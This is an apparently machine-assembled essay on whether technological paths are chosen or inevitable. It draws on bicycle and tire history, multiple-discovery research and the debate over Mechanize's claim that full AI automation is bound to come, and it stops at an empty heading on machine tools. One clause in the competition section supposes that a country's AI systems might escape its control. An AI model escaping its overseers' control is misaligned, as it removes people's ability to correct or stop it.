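# Are AI development paths chosen or inevitable? What the history of automation implies

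## What does it mean to call a technology's path inevitable?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to the result. Its main rival, social shaping, holds that the interests, beliefs and power of particular groups help decide which designs engineers develop and which last. Scholars have debated the two views for decades, mostly using examples such as mills, bicycles and machine tools, and the debate now includes artificial intelligence. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, published an essay in 2025 arguing that full automation will come whatever people decide. That October, US senator Bernie Sanders released a video lecture called "AI could wipe out the working class", which takes for granted that AI will transform the country and the world. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example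 of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticizes Sanders for this and argues that nearly every influential American who talks about AI treats it as an outside force acting on society, while academic specialists think societies shape their technologies. Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling, who study technology policy, agree with the specialists. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026) reports their view that power over social choices in technology shapes the future, and that those who hold this power find the appearance of determinism convenient.

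These people are partly addressing different questions. Sanders also calls for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and much higher taxes on the wealthy, and insists that bold steps could still prevent the outcome he fears. He takes the arrival of the technology as given and argues over who will gain from it. Smith and Stirling want governments to explore a wider range of technologies in the first place, which is compatible with his position.

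### Whose choices, and which outcome?

Nobody can test a claim of inevitability without knowing whose choices it concerns. An outcome is inevitable relative to a group of people if it occurs under every combination of choices they could make. If even one combination would prevent it, the outcome is avoidable, however unlikely the group is to pick that one.

Under this definition, enlarging the group can make an inevitable outcome avoidable, but never the reverse. A larger group has more combinations of actions open to it, including all those in which the added members do what they would have done anyway. For example, a single bicycle maker in 1890 could not have kept air-filled tires off the roads, but Parliament could have banned them.

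Whether a technology's path is inevitable depends much on what it means to say that someone "could" change it. Some people count only the choices that a government or company might realistically make, and others count anything within its physical and legal power. Someone who calls a technology inevitable because "no government would ever agree to stop it" is predicting what governments will do, and in effect concedes that they have the power to stop it.

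It also matters whether the claim is about a capability arriving at all, when it will arrive, in which design, or under whose control. Some of these can be inevitable and others not, even for a single object such as the bicycle tire. William Thomson, a Scot, patented an air-filled tire in 1845, but it failed commercially and people soon forgot it. Another Scot, John Boyd Dunlop, reinvented it in 1886 (Slate, 2014, excerpting a history of bicycle design).

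Two people came up with the pneumatic tire independently, which is decent evidence that its arrival did not depend on either of them. The timing seems much less fixed, since the idea lay unused for about forty years, and for the first part of that period there were no pedal bicycles to put it on. The design was still changing after Dunlop, as later patented versions made the tire detachable so that riders could repair it more easily. Harvey du Cros, a Dubliner, took the lead in organizing the Dunlop company and bought up other people's patents, so a good part of the technology ended up with one firm, though the technology itself did not require this.

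The four claims differ in strength. If a particular design was inevitable, then so was the capability it provides, but the capability could have been inevitable without that design. A common mistake in this debate is to use evidence that a capability was bound to arrive as evidence that its design or control was also inevitable.

### What determinists have claimed

*Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967), the classic modern statement of the idea, is less sweeping than its reputation. It starts from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner, an economist, saw two questions in the remark: why technologies appear in the order they do, and how a given technology affects the society that uses it. The questions are separable, because machines might change social life profoundly and still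 owe their own existence to social causes.

Robert Heilbroner thought that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technical progress has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach hydroelectric power before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before electricity. He called his evidence suggestive and admitted that he knew of no empirical studies. Part of his evidence was that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests that inventors work along a common frontier of knowledge. He also argued that technology makes few leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500) and that scientists could predict its general character twenty-five or even fifty years ahead, though not when each advance would come.

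All this is consistent with a single path of development, but it fits a branching path about as well, since small steps can lead in several directions. To show that inventions cluster, Heilbroner quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying, at least eight methods of geophysical prospecting, and four ways to make uranium explosive. With so many approaches available, somebody was probably going to fly, which supports Heilbroner's case, but the same variety suggests that no particular design was inevitable.

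His argument from constraints is better. A society can build only what its knowledge and workshops allow. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. A useful one required large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to adjust their products to the new machine, which takes specialized firms and a large amount of accumulated capital. These constraints explain why technologies cannot easily arrive before their prerequisites, but they do not establish which of the feasible next steps must come.

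On the second question, Heilbroner argued that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. The steam-mill needed semiskilled or unskilled workers who came to the factory and kept to the machinery's timetable, whereas the hand-mill had craftsmen working at home or in small shops. But he saw limits to technology's influence. The Soviet Union had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism but a different political order. Japan had women office workers and great newspapers with hardly any typewriters or typesetting machines. He settled for what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism", arguing that the computer might lead to either capitalist or communist rule but would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats.

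Of the four claims, Heilbroner's determinism covers the order in which capabilities arrive and some of the work organization that follows. He made no claim about when they would arrive, and he left political control open. He granted that machines reflect social relations as well as mold them, because designers must consider how educated and expensive the workforce is. Even the fixed sequence held only for societies "interested in originating and applying" productive technology, and he accepted that rewards and policy steer where the effort goes. The manufacture of goods from interchangeable parts, for example, started independently in France and England but took root in neither for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America mainly because the government supported it and because labor was expensive and had no guild traditions.

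Later determinists tend to leave out Heilbroner's conclusion that determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which market economies had set technical change loose while the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. On that view, how much is inevitable depends partly on what institutions exist.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber later found that writers were using the same label for three separate ideas. His essay appears in Merritt Roe Smith's *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), which also reprints Heilbroner's. In the normative version, people have come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, and technology seems to run by itself because nobody applies any other standard. The nomological version (from the Greek for "law") is much stronger, holding that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology together permit only one future course,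 which society must follow whatever its culture or politics. In the unintended consequences version, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw, so their makers cannot control what happens.

Bimber thought only the nomological version deserved the name. In the normative version, people's norms determine the path, and people could in principle change those norms. Unforeseen effects show that people don't know the future, not that the future is fixed. By the definition above, only the nomological version makes the path inevitable relative to everyone's choices taken together. It also has the fewest defenders, among them Heilbroner.

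### Fatalism, prediction and competition

Three other ideas travel under the same word, and each supports a different conclusion about what people can do.

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen regardless of what anyone does. Determinism, in the general philosophical sense, is the view that prior causes fix every event, and those causes include human decisions. Even if strict causes governed the whole history of the air tire, that history would have gone differently had racing cyclists not decided to try the tire. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes weak technological determinists as granting that society and technology influence each other but giving technical momentum the larger role. A weak determinist therefore has no reason to be a fatalist, though a strong one comes close to fatalism.

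Predicting that a technology will arrive is easy to confuse with calling it inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the people who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp and a weak one. Its example of the strong camp is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 he asserted that a technological "singularity", a transformation of human life driven by accelerating technology, was certain to come, and that the process leading to it could not yet be predicted and was unimportant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom represents the weak camp. He thinks such a transformation requires that present trends continue and that superintelligence be feasible, both of which he considers likely but not guaranteed.

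Bostrom's position is a forecast, so it includes a guess about what people will choose. Trends in AI continue only if somebody keeps paying for the chips. A forecaster can put the probability of an outcome at 95% and still regard it as avoidable, because they doubt that anyone will act to avoid it. Leaving human reactions out altogether is also an error. Jedlička criticizes a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach the singularity, on the explicit assumption that nothing but limited resources disturbs them. Such a model may be informative about the technical process, but it cannot be evidence that intervention would fail, because it contains no intervention.

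The claim about economic competition is the most serious of the three. Firms or states that decline a profitable technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so it spreads even if many of the adopters would have preferred a world without it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has developed a version of this claim in which military and economic rivalry drives the selection, and Vinge added a similar mechanism to his own argument in 1993. The outcome can be inevitable for each competitor alone, but all of them together, or a government with authority over them, can still avoid it if they can enforce an agreement. That is hard, but the difficulty is one of enforcement and trust and has little to do with any inner logic of machines. Heilbroner had seen part of this when he wrote that technology came to look like an impersonal force under the market, especially because laissez-faire ideology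 held back political control.

Competition between firms also can't settle the choice between two designs that cost about the same and sell about equally well, so something else must determine which one is adopted.

### How groups shape a design

The usual complaint about determinism is that it explains history only over long periods. The step from hand-mill to steam-mill took centuries, and the choices people face about a new machine fall within such a step. Heilbroner partly conceded this when he suggested that scientific knowledge had grown in roughly the same sequence in Greece, China, the Arab world and modern Europe, provided "one looks to broad outlines and not to inner detail". The historian Thomas Misa observed more generally that authors who write about whole epochs tend to find machines driving events, while those who study single firms or inventions tend to find people making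 decisions. The two camps may disagree partly because they study different scales.

Social shaping began as a program for studying in detail what shapes technology. Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman coined the term in a 1985 collection, as Pittinsky (2019) recounts in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*. They thought it valid to study technology's effects on society, but such study skips the prior question of what shaped the technology. The second edition, MacKenzie and Wajcman's *The social shaping of technology* (1999), covers factories, homes and weapons, and challenges the assumption that people may welcome or protest against technical change but cannot fundamentally alter it.

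The best-known method for answering the prior question comes from Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), which uses the bicycle as its example. Conventional histories trace a line from the early "boneshaker" through the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing, to the modern machine with two equal wheels and a chain. Pinch and Bijker objected that this line is visible only in hindsight. In the 1880s, several quite different machines were serious rivals. Linear histories treat safer variants of the high-wheeler, such as the Facile of 1879, as amusing dead ends, yet manufacturers produced and sold some of them. The same histories present Lawson's Bicyclette as a forerunner, although it failed commercially. Pinch and Bijker proposed describing development as repeated variation and selection, and asking why each variant died or survived.

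Their answer begins with *relevant social groups*, which are sets of people, organized or not, who attach the same meaning to an artifact. These include people who reject the artifact as well as those who buy it. Pinch and Bijker include the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and thrust sticks into their wheels. They also treat women as a separate group from other cyclists, because convention kept women off the Ordinary. In 1885, a magazine columnist told one young woman that riding might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. The groups matter because a feature becomes a problem only when some group has trouble with it.

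Different groups can therefore see the same object as different machines, which Pinch and Bijker call *interpretive flexibility*. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* describes how two groups saw the Ordinary bicycle. To women it was the Unsafe machine, which caught their skirts and threw them from a height. To athletic young men it was the Macho machine, good for impressing women, and the danger was presumably part of the appeal. Engineers trying to improve the bicycle for women would have built a different one from engineers trying to improve it for these men.

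*Closure* is the point at which people stop arguing over a technology's design and the design settles. It can happen rhetorically, when makers declare a problem solved and enough people believe them, or by redefinition, when a design wins as the answer to a different problem. The air tire is the standard example of redefinition. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, according to teaching notes in the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *The Social Construction*. It was unpopular because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and because sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. They adopted it when it turned out to be fast, so the design settled without the groups agreeing on what it was for.

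In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Winner (1980) agreed that social forces shape technologies but thought that this view, taken literally, made the technologies themselves irrelevant, because only the power behind them would matter. He argued that artifacts can have politics, meaning arrangements of power and authority, in two ways. First, a design can settle a dispute within a community. Second, a technology may require, or at least strongly favor, a particular political order. Some opponents of nuclear power, for example, predicted that it would push society toward authoritarian rule. Winner considered claims of this second kind much harder to establish.

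Winner's famous example of a design that settles a dispute is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Relying on a biography by Robert Caro, he wrote that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed the story, partly on the ground that the parkways were closed to buses anyway. Another of Winner's examples is better supported. For decades, architects and engineers produced buildings, buses and sidewalks that many disabled people could not use. They did so mostly out of neglect, but the designs kept disabled people out of public life as effectively as a deliberate plan would have.

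Winner also distinguished two kinds of decision, which correspond to arrival and design. The first is whether to adopt a technology at all. The second concerns its features once people have decided to adopt it, such as the route of a power line or the kind of access a computer system allows. As an example of the second, he cited the historian David Noble's work, then in progress, on two ways of automating machine tools. They used similar components but had different consequences for the power of managers and workers.

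### What groups cannot negotiate

One criticism of social constructionists is that they neglect power. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, point out that Pinch and Bijker's scheme treats the groups as roughly equal and assumes that all the relevant ones take part. Some are never included, and a researcher who finds groups by asking known participants to name others may not notice who is missing. The scheme also doesn't explain why one group's meaning prevailed. A firm that holds patents and can afford to defend them has a capacity that other groups lack, and such differences are a large part of how technologies are selected.

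The theory's other omission is the physical and economic limits on what anyone can build or sell, which matter even in its own example, the bicycle. The Ordinary's pedals drove the front wheel directly, and with no gears, as IMechE's *Revolutions that freed the masses* notes, wheel size determined speed. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. For a wheel 1.5 meters in diameter, that is about 4.7 meters, or some 17 kilometers an hour at sixty turns a minute. A wheel half the size gives half the speed at the same pedaling rate. Young men's taste for danger may have helped to sell the high-wheeler, but anyone who wanted speed from a direct drive would have needed a big wheel. Chains later made gearing practical, so low machines such as John Kemp Starley's Rover Safety of 1885 could go fast without a big wheel.

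The air tire raises the same difficulty. Its reputation changed because riders won races on it from 1889 onward, as Slate recounts. How much speed mattered depended on cyclists, but the tire was faster because of the physical properties of rubber and air, and no group could have made it faster by negotiation.

Cost limits the options in a similar way. Heilbroner observed that few adopt labor-saving machinery where labor is cheap, or mass production where there is no mass market, whatever meanings people attach to the machines. These limits still usually leave more than one workable design, as they did in the 1880s, when the high-wheel bicycle had rivals. But a second design on paper is weak evidence that anyone had a real choice. To establish that the choice was real, a historian has to show that the losing design would have done the job at a tolerable price, or that it failed to do so only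 because nobody paid to develop it.

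## How strong is the argument that full automation by AI is bound to come?

The most explicit recent case for this comes from three people at the automation start-up Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People may put barriers in its way, but these only delay the moment when it reaches the valley floor. The three have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument false. It runs roughly as follows:

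1. Inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention follows soon, often from several people at once.
3. Isolated societies with similar problems arrive at the same technologies, because there is often only one efficient solution.
4. Competition defeats restraint. When a technology gives its adopters a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
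5. In the long run, machines that replace workers entirely will outcompete machines that assist them.

They conclude that AI will eventually automate virtually every job, and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for somebody else to do it. They base this on a more general thesis that, whatever people decide now, they will end up with much the same inventions, in much the same order and "in roughly the same way". This thesis covers whether inventions arrive, in what order and in what form, and the evidence for these three claims is very uneven.

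### How long inventions wait

Nobody in this debate denies that inventions have prerequisites. The most detailed reply to the essay is Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*. Drago too has something to sell, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI meant to serve individual users. He accepts the point about prerequisites but thinks it leaves people free to decide what to build next. For example, defenses against computer attacks don't have to come after the means of attack. Prerequisites also don't limit how late an invention can come, so the argument needs the further premise that inventions follow soon after they become possible.

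Barnett and colleagues' example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. From the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, they infer that enough computing power for such a model first became available around 2020, only about two years earlier. But the computing power was available because companies had been buying the chips, and the research depended on other decisions. Drago points out that Google published its work on the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, although this was not the most profitable choice. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. If these people had decided otherwise, the prerequisites might have taken years longer to assemble, and the short wait once the computing power was available is no evidence against that.

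Other inventions were delayed much longer. In an excerpt on (Roughly) Daily, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, cites the historian Joan Bromberg's observation that the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Revolvers date back to the 1500s, some three centuries before they became common weapons, according to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, which describes a project to map major inventions and their prerequisites.

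Even these cases probably understate the typical wait between a device becoming feasible and somebody inventing it, because historians can measure the wait only for devices that were eventually invented. They can't include a device that has been feasible since 1950 but that nobody has thought of yet.

### What multiple discovery shows

Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* recounts that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 simultaneous discoveries in 1922, and that Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is in principle the normal case, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. The technology writer Kevin Kelly later used the same evidence on his blog, The Technium, reasoning that if a discovery had to happen, the people making it should be interchangeable.

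In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews attempts to measure how often people make the same discovery independently. He argues that lists of such discoveries prove only that they can happen, since nobody compiled the lists by taking a complete set of ideas and counting the duplicates. Studies that do count find low rates. When Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used records that structural biologists deposit before publication, and found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. At the US patent office, formal disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of applications.

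Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how likely an abandoned idea is to stay unpublished. If the chance that someone else publishes it is *p* in any year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2% to 3%, a typical abandoned idea has a 54% to 67% chance of still being unpublished after twenty years.

The calculation treats all ideas alike, but AI is not a typical idea. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already expect to be important, and Potter's own count supports this. Potter took about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found at least one other plausible attempt or description for 105 of them (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). The 55% figure includes some generous cases. For example, it counts a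 transistor-like device that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926, though he almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the time.

Neither figure shows how many of these inventions would have come anyway. Most people stop working on a problem once somebody else has solved it, so we can't see which rivals would have solved it a few years later. Merton emphasized this, and it probably means that the counts are too low. But it is hard to test, because nobody keeps records of discoveries that people gave up on.

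The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2012 that almost all major inventions came from two or more teams at nearly the same time. He saw this as a problem for patent law, which is supposed to reward lone geniuses for inventions nobody else would have made. He thought a better justification might be that patents start races to invent. If so, some simultaneous inventions happened because governments offered patents to whoever came first. Policy then helped produce the pattern that determinists cite as evidence that policy matters little.

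Thousands of people at rival companies are now working on AI that can do whole jobs. If any one of them quit, or Mechanize closed, somebody else would very probably succeed. The history of multiple discovery is good evidence for this, but it can't show that the invention would still come if all of them stopped, because every case on the lists of multiple discoveries involves people who were trying.

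The famous cases give conflicting evidence about design. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminum by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through the solution. Chemistry explains why they arrived at the same design as well as the same product. Aluminum oxide melts only above 2,000°C, and very few substances will dissolve it at a temperature that a factory can manage.

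Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray are a less clear example of simultaneous invention. On February 14, 1876, Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an unfinished invention, for a very similar device. Potter could not decide whether Gray had seriously tried to build a telephone or had only described one, and historians still argue about whether Bell borrowed from Gray's filing. Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, fought Bell's company until 1879 and lost. The telephone would have been invented without Bell, but patent law gave his company control of it.

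Lists of independent inventions can mislead by leaving out differences in design. Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot invented different kinds of photography, though Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* counts them among several people who independently came upon "the same process". Daguerre produced a single image on a metal plate, while Talbot made a paper negative from which he could print many copies. Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine of 1882 was also of a different type from the one Charles Parsons built in 1884. Michaël Bikard, who uses citations to find pairs of papers that report the same discovery, writes on INSEAD Knowledge that some of these pairs match more closely than others.

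### What happens when societies are cut off from each other

The essay's other historical evidence is the meeting of Hernán Cortés and the Aztecs in 1519. Barnett and colleagues write that, after more than 10,000 years of separation, the Spanish and the Aztecs both had terraced and irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, monumental stone buildings and the concept of zero. Both also had a monarch, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes.

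The list is striking, but some of its examples are weaker than they look. Zero, for instance, reached Europe from India through the Islamic world, so Europeans did not invent it independently. The essay also says that separated civilizations developed the wheel independently. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one of them over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that there were no animals to pull carts. Drago rejects it because people can push wheelbarrows and the Incas had llamas, which they used to carry loads but not to pull anything. This isn't conclusive, since llamas are small and the Andes are steep, so carts may not have been worth building there. But in that case the efficient solution depended on local conditions, and not every society was bound to develop the wheeled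 cart.

The comparison also omits differences between the two societies. Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of the essay, accuses it of cherry-picking and notes that one society had a seafaring empire while the other stayed on its own continent. The Aztecs lacked the Spaniards' steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships. Even if they would have developed these eventually, the two continents were centuries or millennia apart on some of the most consequential technologies in history. Such gaps are compatible with the claim that technologies are bound to arrive eventually, but they make the comparison useless for predicting when.

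Choosing "civilizations" as the sample can also make the argument circular. Maas observes in *No True Scotland* that if people define a civilization as a society with certain technologies, then it is circular to claim that all civilizations converge on those technologies. He mentions Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. Maas also quotes a later essay in which Robert Heilbroner said that the path of technical change is much easier to trace in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome, because a capitalist economy guided technical change there. If Heilbroner was right, neither determinists nor their critics can learn much from the Aztecs about how technology develops now.

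Barnett and colleagues add an analogy from biology. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, independently evolved camera-like eyes, each with a lens, an iris and a retina. But vertebrate eyes have a blind spot and octopus eyes don't, because vertebrate nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and have to pass through the retina to leave the eye. Insects see with compound eyes, which work on a different principle. Sight was useful enough to evolve many times, but it evolved in several forms.

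A fairer test would start two groups with the same knowledge, separate them, and see whether they kept making the same discoveries. Wars have come close to doing this. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, which found that the share of citations going to the enemy side's papers fell by 85%. Judging by the titles, the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Soviet and American mathematicians' research had also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

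These separations were short, and the evidence from them concerns research papers rather than technologies. Clancy adds that the arrival of Soviet work after 1990 had no obvious large effect on the quality of mathematics, so perhaps neither side had missed much that was essential. His view in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* is that people can probably change the timing, order and details of technologies a good deal, but that the major kinds would tend to appear eventually. The evidence fits that view much better than the claim that technologies would develop "in roughly the same way".

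Lichkovski goes further, arguing that histories diverge because a few people and events have enormous influence. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A nuclear war might have stopped technical progress for a very long time, so the example counts against the claim that nothing people do could change the outcome. But it doesn't show that societies that avoid such a war would end up with different technologies. Small disturbances can change a storm's path without changing the order of the seasons. Lichkovski's argument depends on disturbances to technology adding up rather than fading, and he doesn't really have a reason to think they do.

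His example of movable type is stronger. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed much less in China, partly because printers there needed type for thousands of different characters. Movable type appeared in both China and Europe, but its timing and consequences depended heavily on the place.

### Can competition force the outcome?

Even if all this history supported the determinists, it would show only that people tend to invent the same things. An invention can sit unused, as the air tire did, so the argument also needs a reason why societies must adopt what they invent. Allan Dafoe supplied the best one in 2015, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". Societies compete for wealth and power. Those that adopt advantageous technologies, and reorganize themselves to exploit them, tend to grow or conquer others, while the rest decline or copy the leaders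 for fear of declining. Eventually, the surviving societies look as though technology had determined their form, even though people made every decision.

Dafoe described limits to this mechanism, most prominently scale. Over centuries and across many societies, competition has time to remove the losers, but within one firm or one decade there may be plenty of room for choice, and at that scale the social-shaping view can be correct. The competitive pressure also has to be strong. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns kept most foreigners out for two centuries and could let its firearms fall behind, until American warships arrived in 1853. Finally, the technology must give an advantage large enough, and early enough, to affect who survives.

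AI meets some of these conditions. The United States and China are serious rivals, and a large lead in automated research or weapons could matter to both within years. This is good support for the prediction that neither will give up advanced AI unilaterally, but weaker support for the prediction that virtually all jobs will be automated. A country has to keep up with its rivals in what makes it rich and powerful, and it can do that while keeping human teachers in its primary schools. Full automation would not be an advantage if it made a country unstable or if the country's AI systems escaped its control, although a government might learn this too late.

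Barnett and colleagues accept that societies can restrain some technologies. In their view, nuclear power had good substitutes and human cloning would pay off too slowly, whereas nuclear weapons and encryption offered something unique and spread anyway. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any technology that people forgo turns out not to have been decisive. The charge is fair to the essay as written, but someone could make the premise testable by estimating a technology's advantage before knowing whether societies adopted it, and then checking. The essay contains no such estimates, so its examples illustrate the premise but don't test it.

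Drago's counterexample is renewable energy. For a long time wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels, and governments and investors paid to develop them until they could. Barnett and colleagues can reply that they exempt cases like energy, which has many sources. But solar power became a good substitute because people spent money to make it one. Whether a technology is irreplaceable can therefore depend on earlier choices, which is a stronger objection to the premise than the complaint about falsifiability.

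Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, thinks the essay ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. A civilization that could form and carry out common intentions would be able to choose among technologies. This objection counts against calling full automation "inevitable", because people can change the institutions that make agreements between rivals enforceable. It is much less convincing as a forecast, because Kulveit gives little evidence for his belief that the long-run trend is toward more coordination, and institutions may improve far more slowly than AI does.

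A more abstract argument for inevitability does not depend on competition. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a line of research only postpones it. As instruments and understanding improve, the neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough, or somebody reaches the same capability by another route.

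Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop even with unlimited effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could, even though research in general continues. The second possibility matters for AI because a permanent, effective ban on fully autonomous AI would refute the conjecture if other research continued. A catastrophe that ended all research would not refute it, because the conjecture applies only if research continues. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would therefore be circular.

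Bostrom's claim is also weaker than the Mechanize argument requires, and it sets no date. He says that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have happened at a very different time or not at all, and that obtaining a capability doesn't mean people will use it in any particular way, or even use it. The ability to automate every job is a capability in his sense, so his claim doesn't imply that people who had it would actually automate every job.

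### Replacing workers or equipping them

Barnett and colleagues rely on the premise that full substitutes beat tools to argue that AI able to do whole jobs will be used to do them. To illustrate, they compare giving a human cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm with building a humanoid robot that does the whole job. The equipped cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of cleaners limits how many rooms get cleaned. But a manufacturer could build a thousand robots, which could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present.

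The reasoning is sound for jobs like this one, where customers want the result and the worker's presence is only a cost. It is harder to extend to virtually every job. The argument's premise is that a machine could in principle perform any task, but the machine may still be more expensive than a person, or the customer may want a person. Player pianos have been able to play without a pianist for more than a century, and audiences still pay to hear pianists.

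Drago disputes this premise most directly. He expects a large market for AI that keeps people employable, because many people will pay to stay in the economy, and he thinks that companies with millions of individual customers could improve their products faster than those selling to a few big companies. He also observed in 2025 that AI which assists people was more useful than AI agents, which Barnett and colleagues accepted for the short run. Agents have become much more capable since then, so that observation is now weak evidence. His market argument is unresolved, but Drago admits that he can't guarantee that augmentation would stay competitive, and that its customers lose their purchasing power if automation comes first. He has shown that another outcome is possible, but its likelihood depends on the economics of augmentation, for which both sides offer little more than thought experiments.

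### From "it will come" to "we should hasten it"

Barnett and colleagues say that if full automation is inevitable, the only choice left is whether to hasten it. But they also allow that, even then, people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. And inevitability by itself is no reason to hurry, just as few people see the inevitability of death as a reason to die sooner.

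Drago is wrong to reply that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. Someone can consistently believe that a cure for a disease is certain to come and still work to get it ten years sooner. The founders do need a separate argument that sooner is better, and they give one in a short passage near the end, which mentions vast material abundance, an age of invention, and medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people now living.

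Barnett, one of the founders, has made a forecast that counts against this. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, he guessed that there was about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on government transfers, investments or charity. Drago doubts that states would keep paying citizens whose work they no longer need. Either way, what happens to people without wages depends on ownership, taxes and political rights. These take time to arrange, and the arrival of the technology doesn't settle them.

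A determinist can take this worry seriously too. *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the essay, compares automation with the end of the British Empire. On this view, Britain was bound to lose its colonies, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if the outcome is fixed, reaching it faster leaves less time to prepare, and anyone who chooses to go faster is responsible for that.

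Even a small drop in the chance of a good outcome can outweigh the benefit of automating sooner. Suppose that full automation brings the same benefit every year for 500 years if it goes well, and none if it goes badly. Bringing it forward by one year adds at most one year of benefit, so haste is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than about 0.2 percentage points. For someone who counts only the next 50 years, perhaps because they care mainly about people alive today, the threshold rises to about 2 points. A year's delay would also mean more deaths if the cures are real, so the case for speed has some force. But it depends on how much a year of preparation would improve the odds, and none of the five premises helps to estimate that.

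## Did managers' wish for control decide the machine-tool case?

When American companies began to automate machine tools in the 1950s, they chose numerical control (NC), in which a programmer writes coded instructions away from the machine. They passed over record-playback, in which a machinist cuts the first part by hand and the machine records and repeats the motions. In *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, Noble (2011) argues that they did so mainly because managers wanted to take decisions about machining away from machinists, and record-playback left those decisions on the shop floor.

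Two other explanations compete with his. NC may have been the better machine for the money, or one rich customer, the US Air Force, may have paid the industry to build what it needed. All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations. If managers chose NC for control, they should have preferred it even for parts that record-playback could make as cheaply, and should then have kept machinists away from the programming. If they chose it for cost and performance, NC should have gone first to work that machinists could not do, and spread to ordinary shops as its price fell, whether or not they had labor trouble. If NC won because of Air Force funding, it should have started among military contractors, in a form that suited aircraft, and countries without such a buyer should have ended up with something else.

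### What record-playback couldn't do

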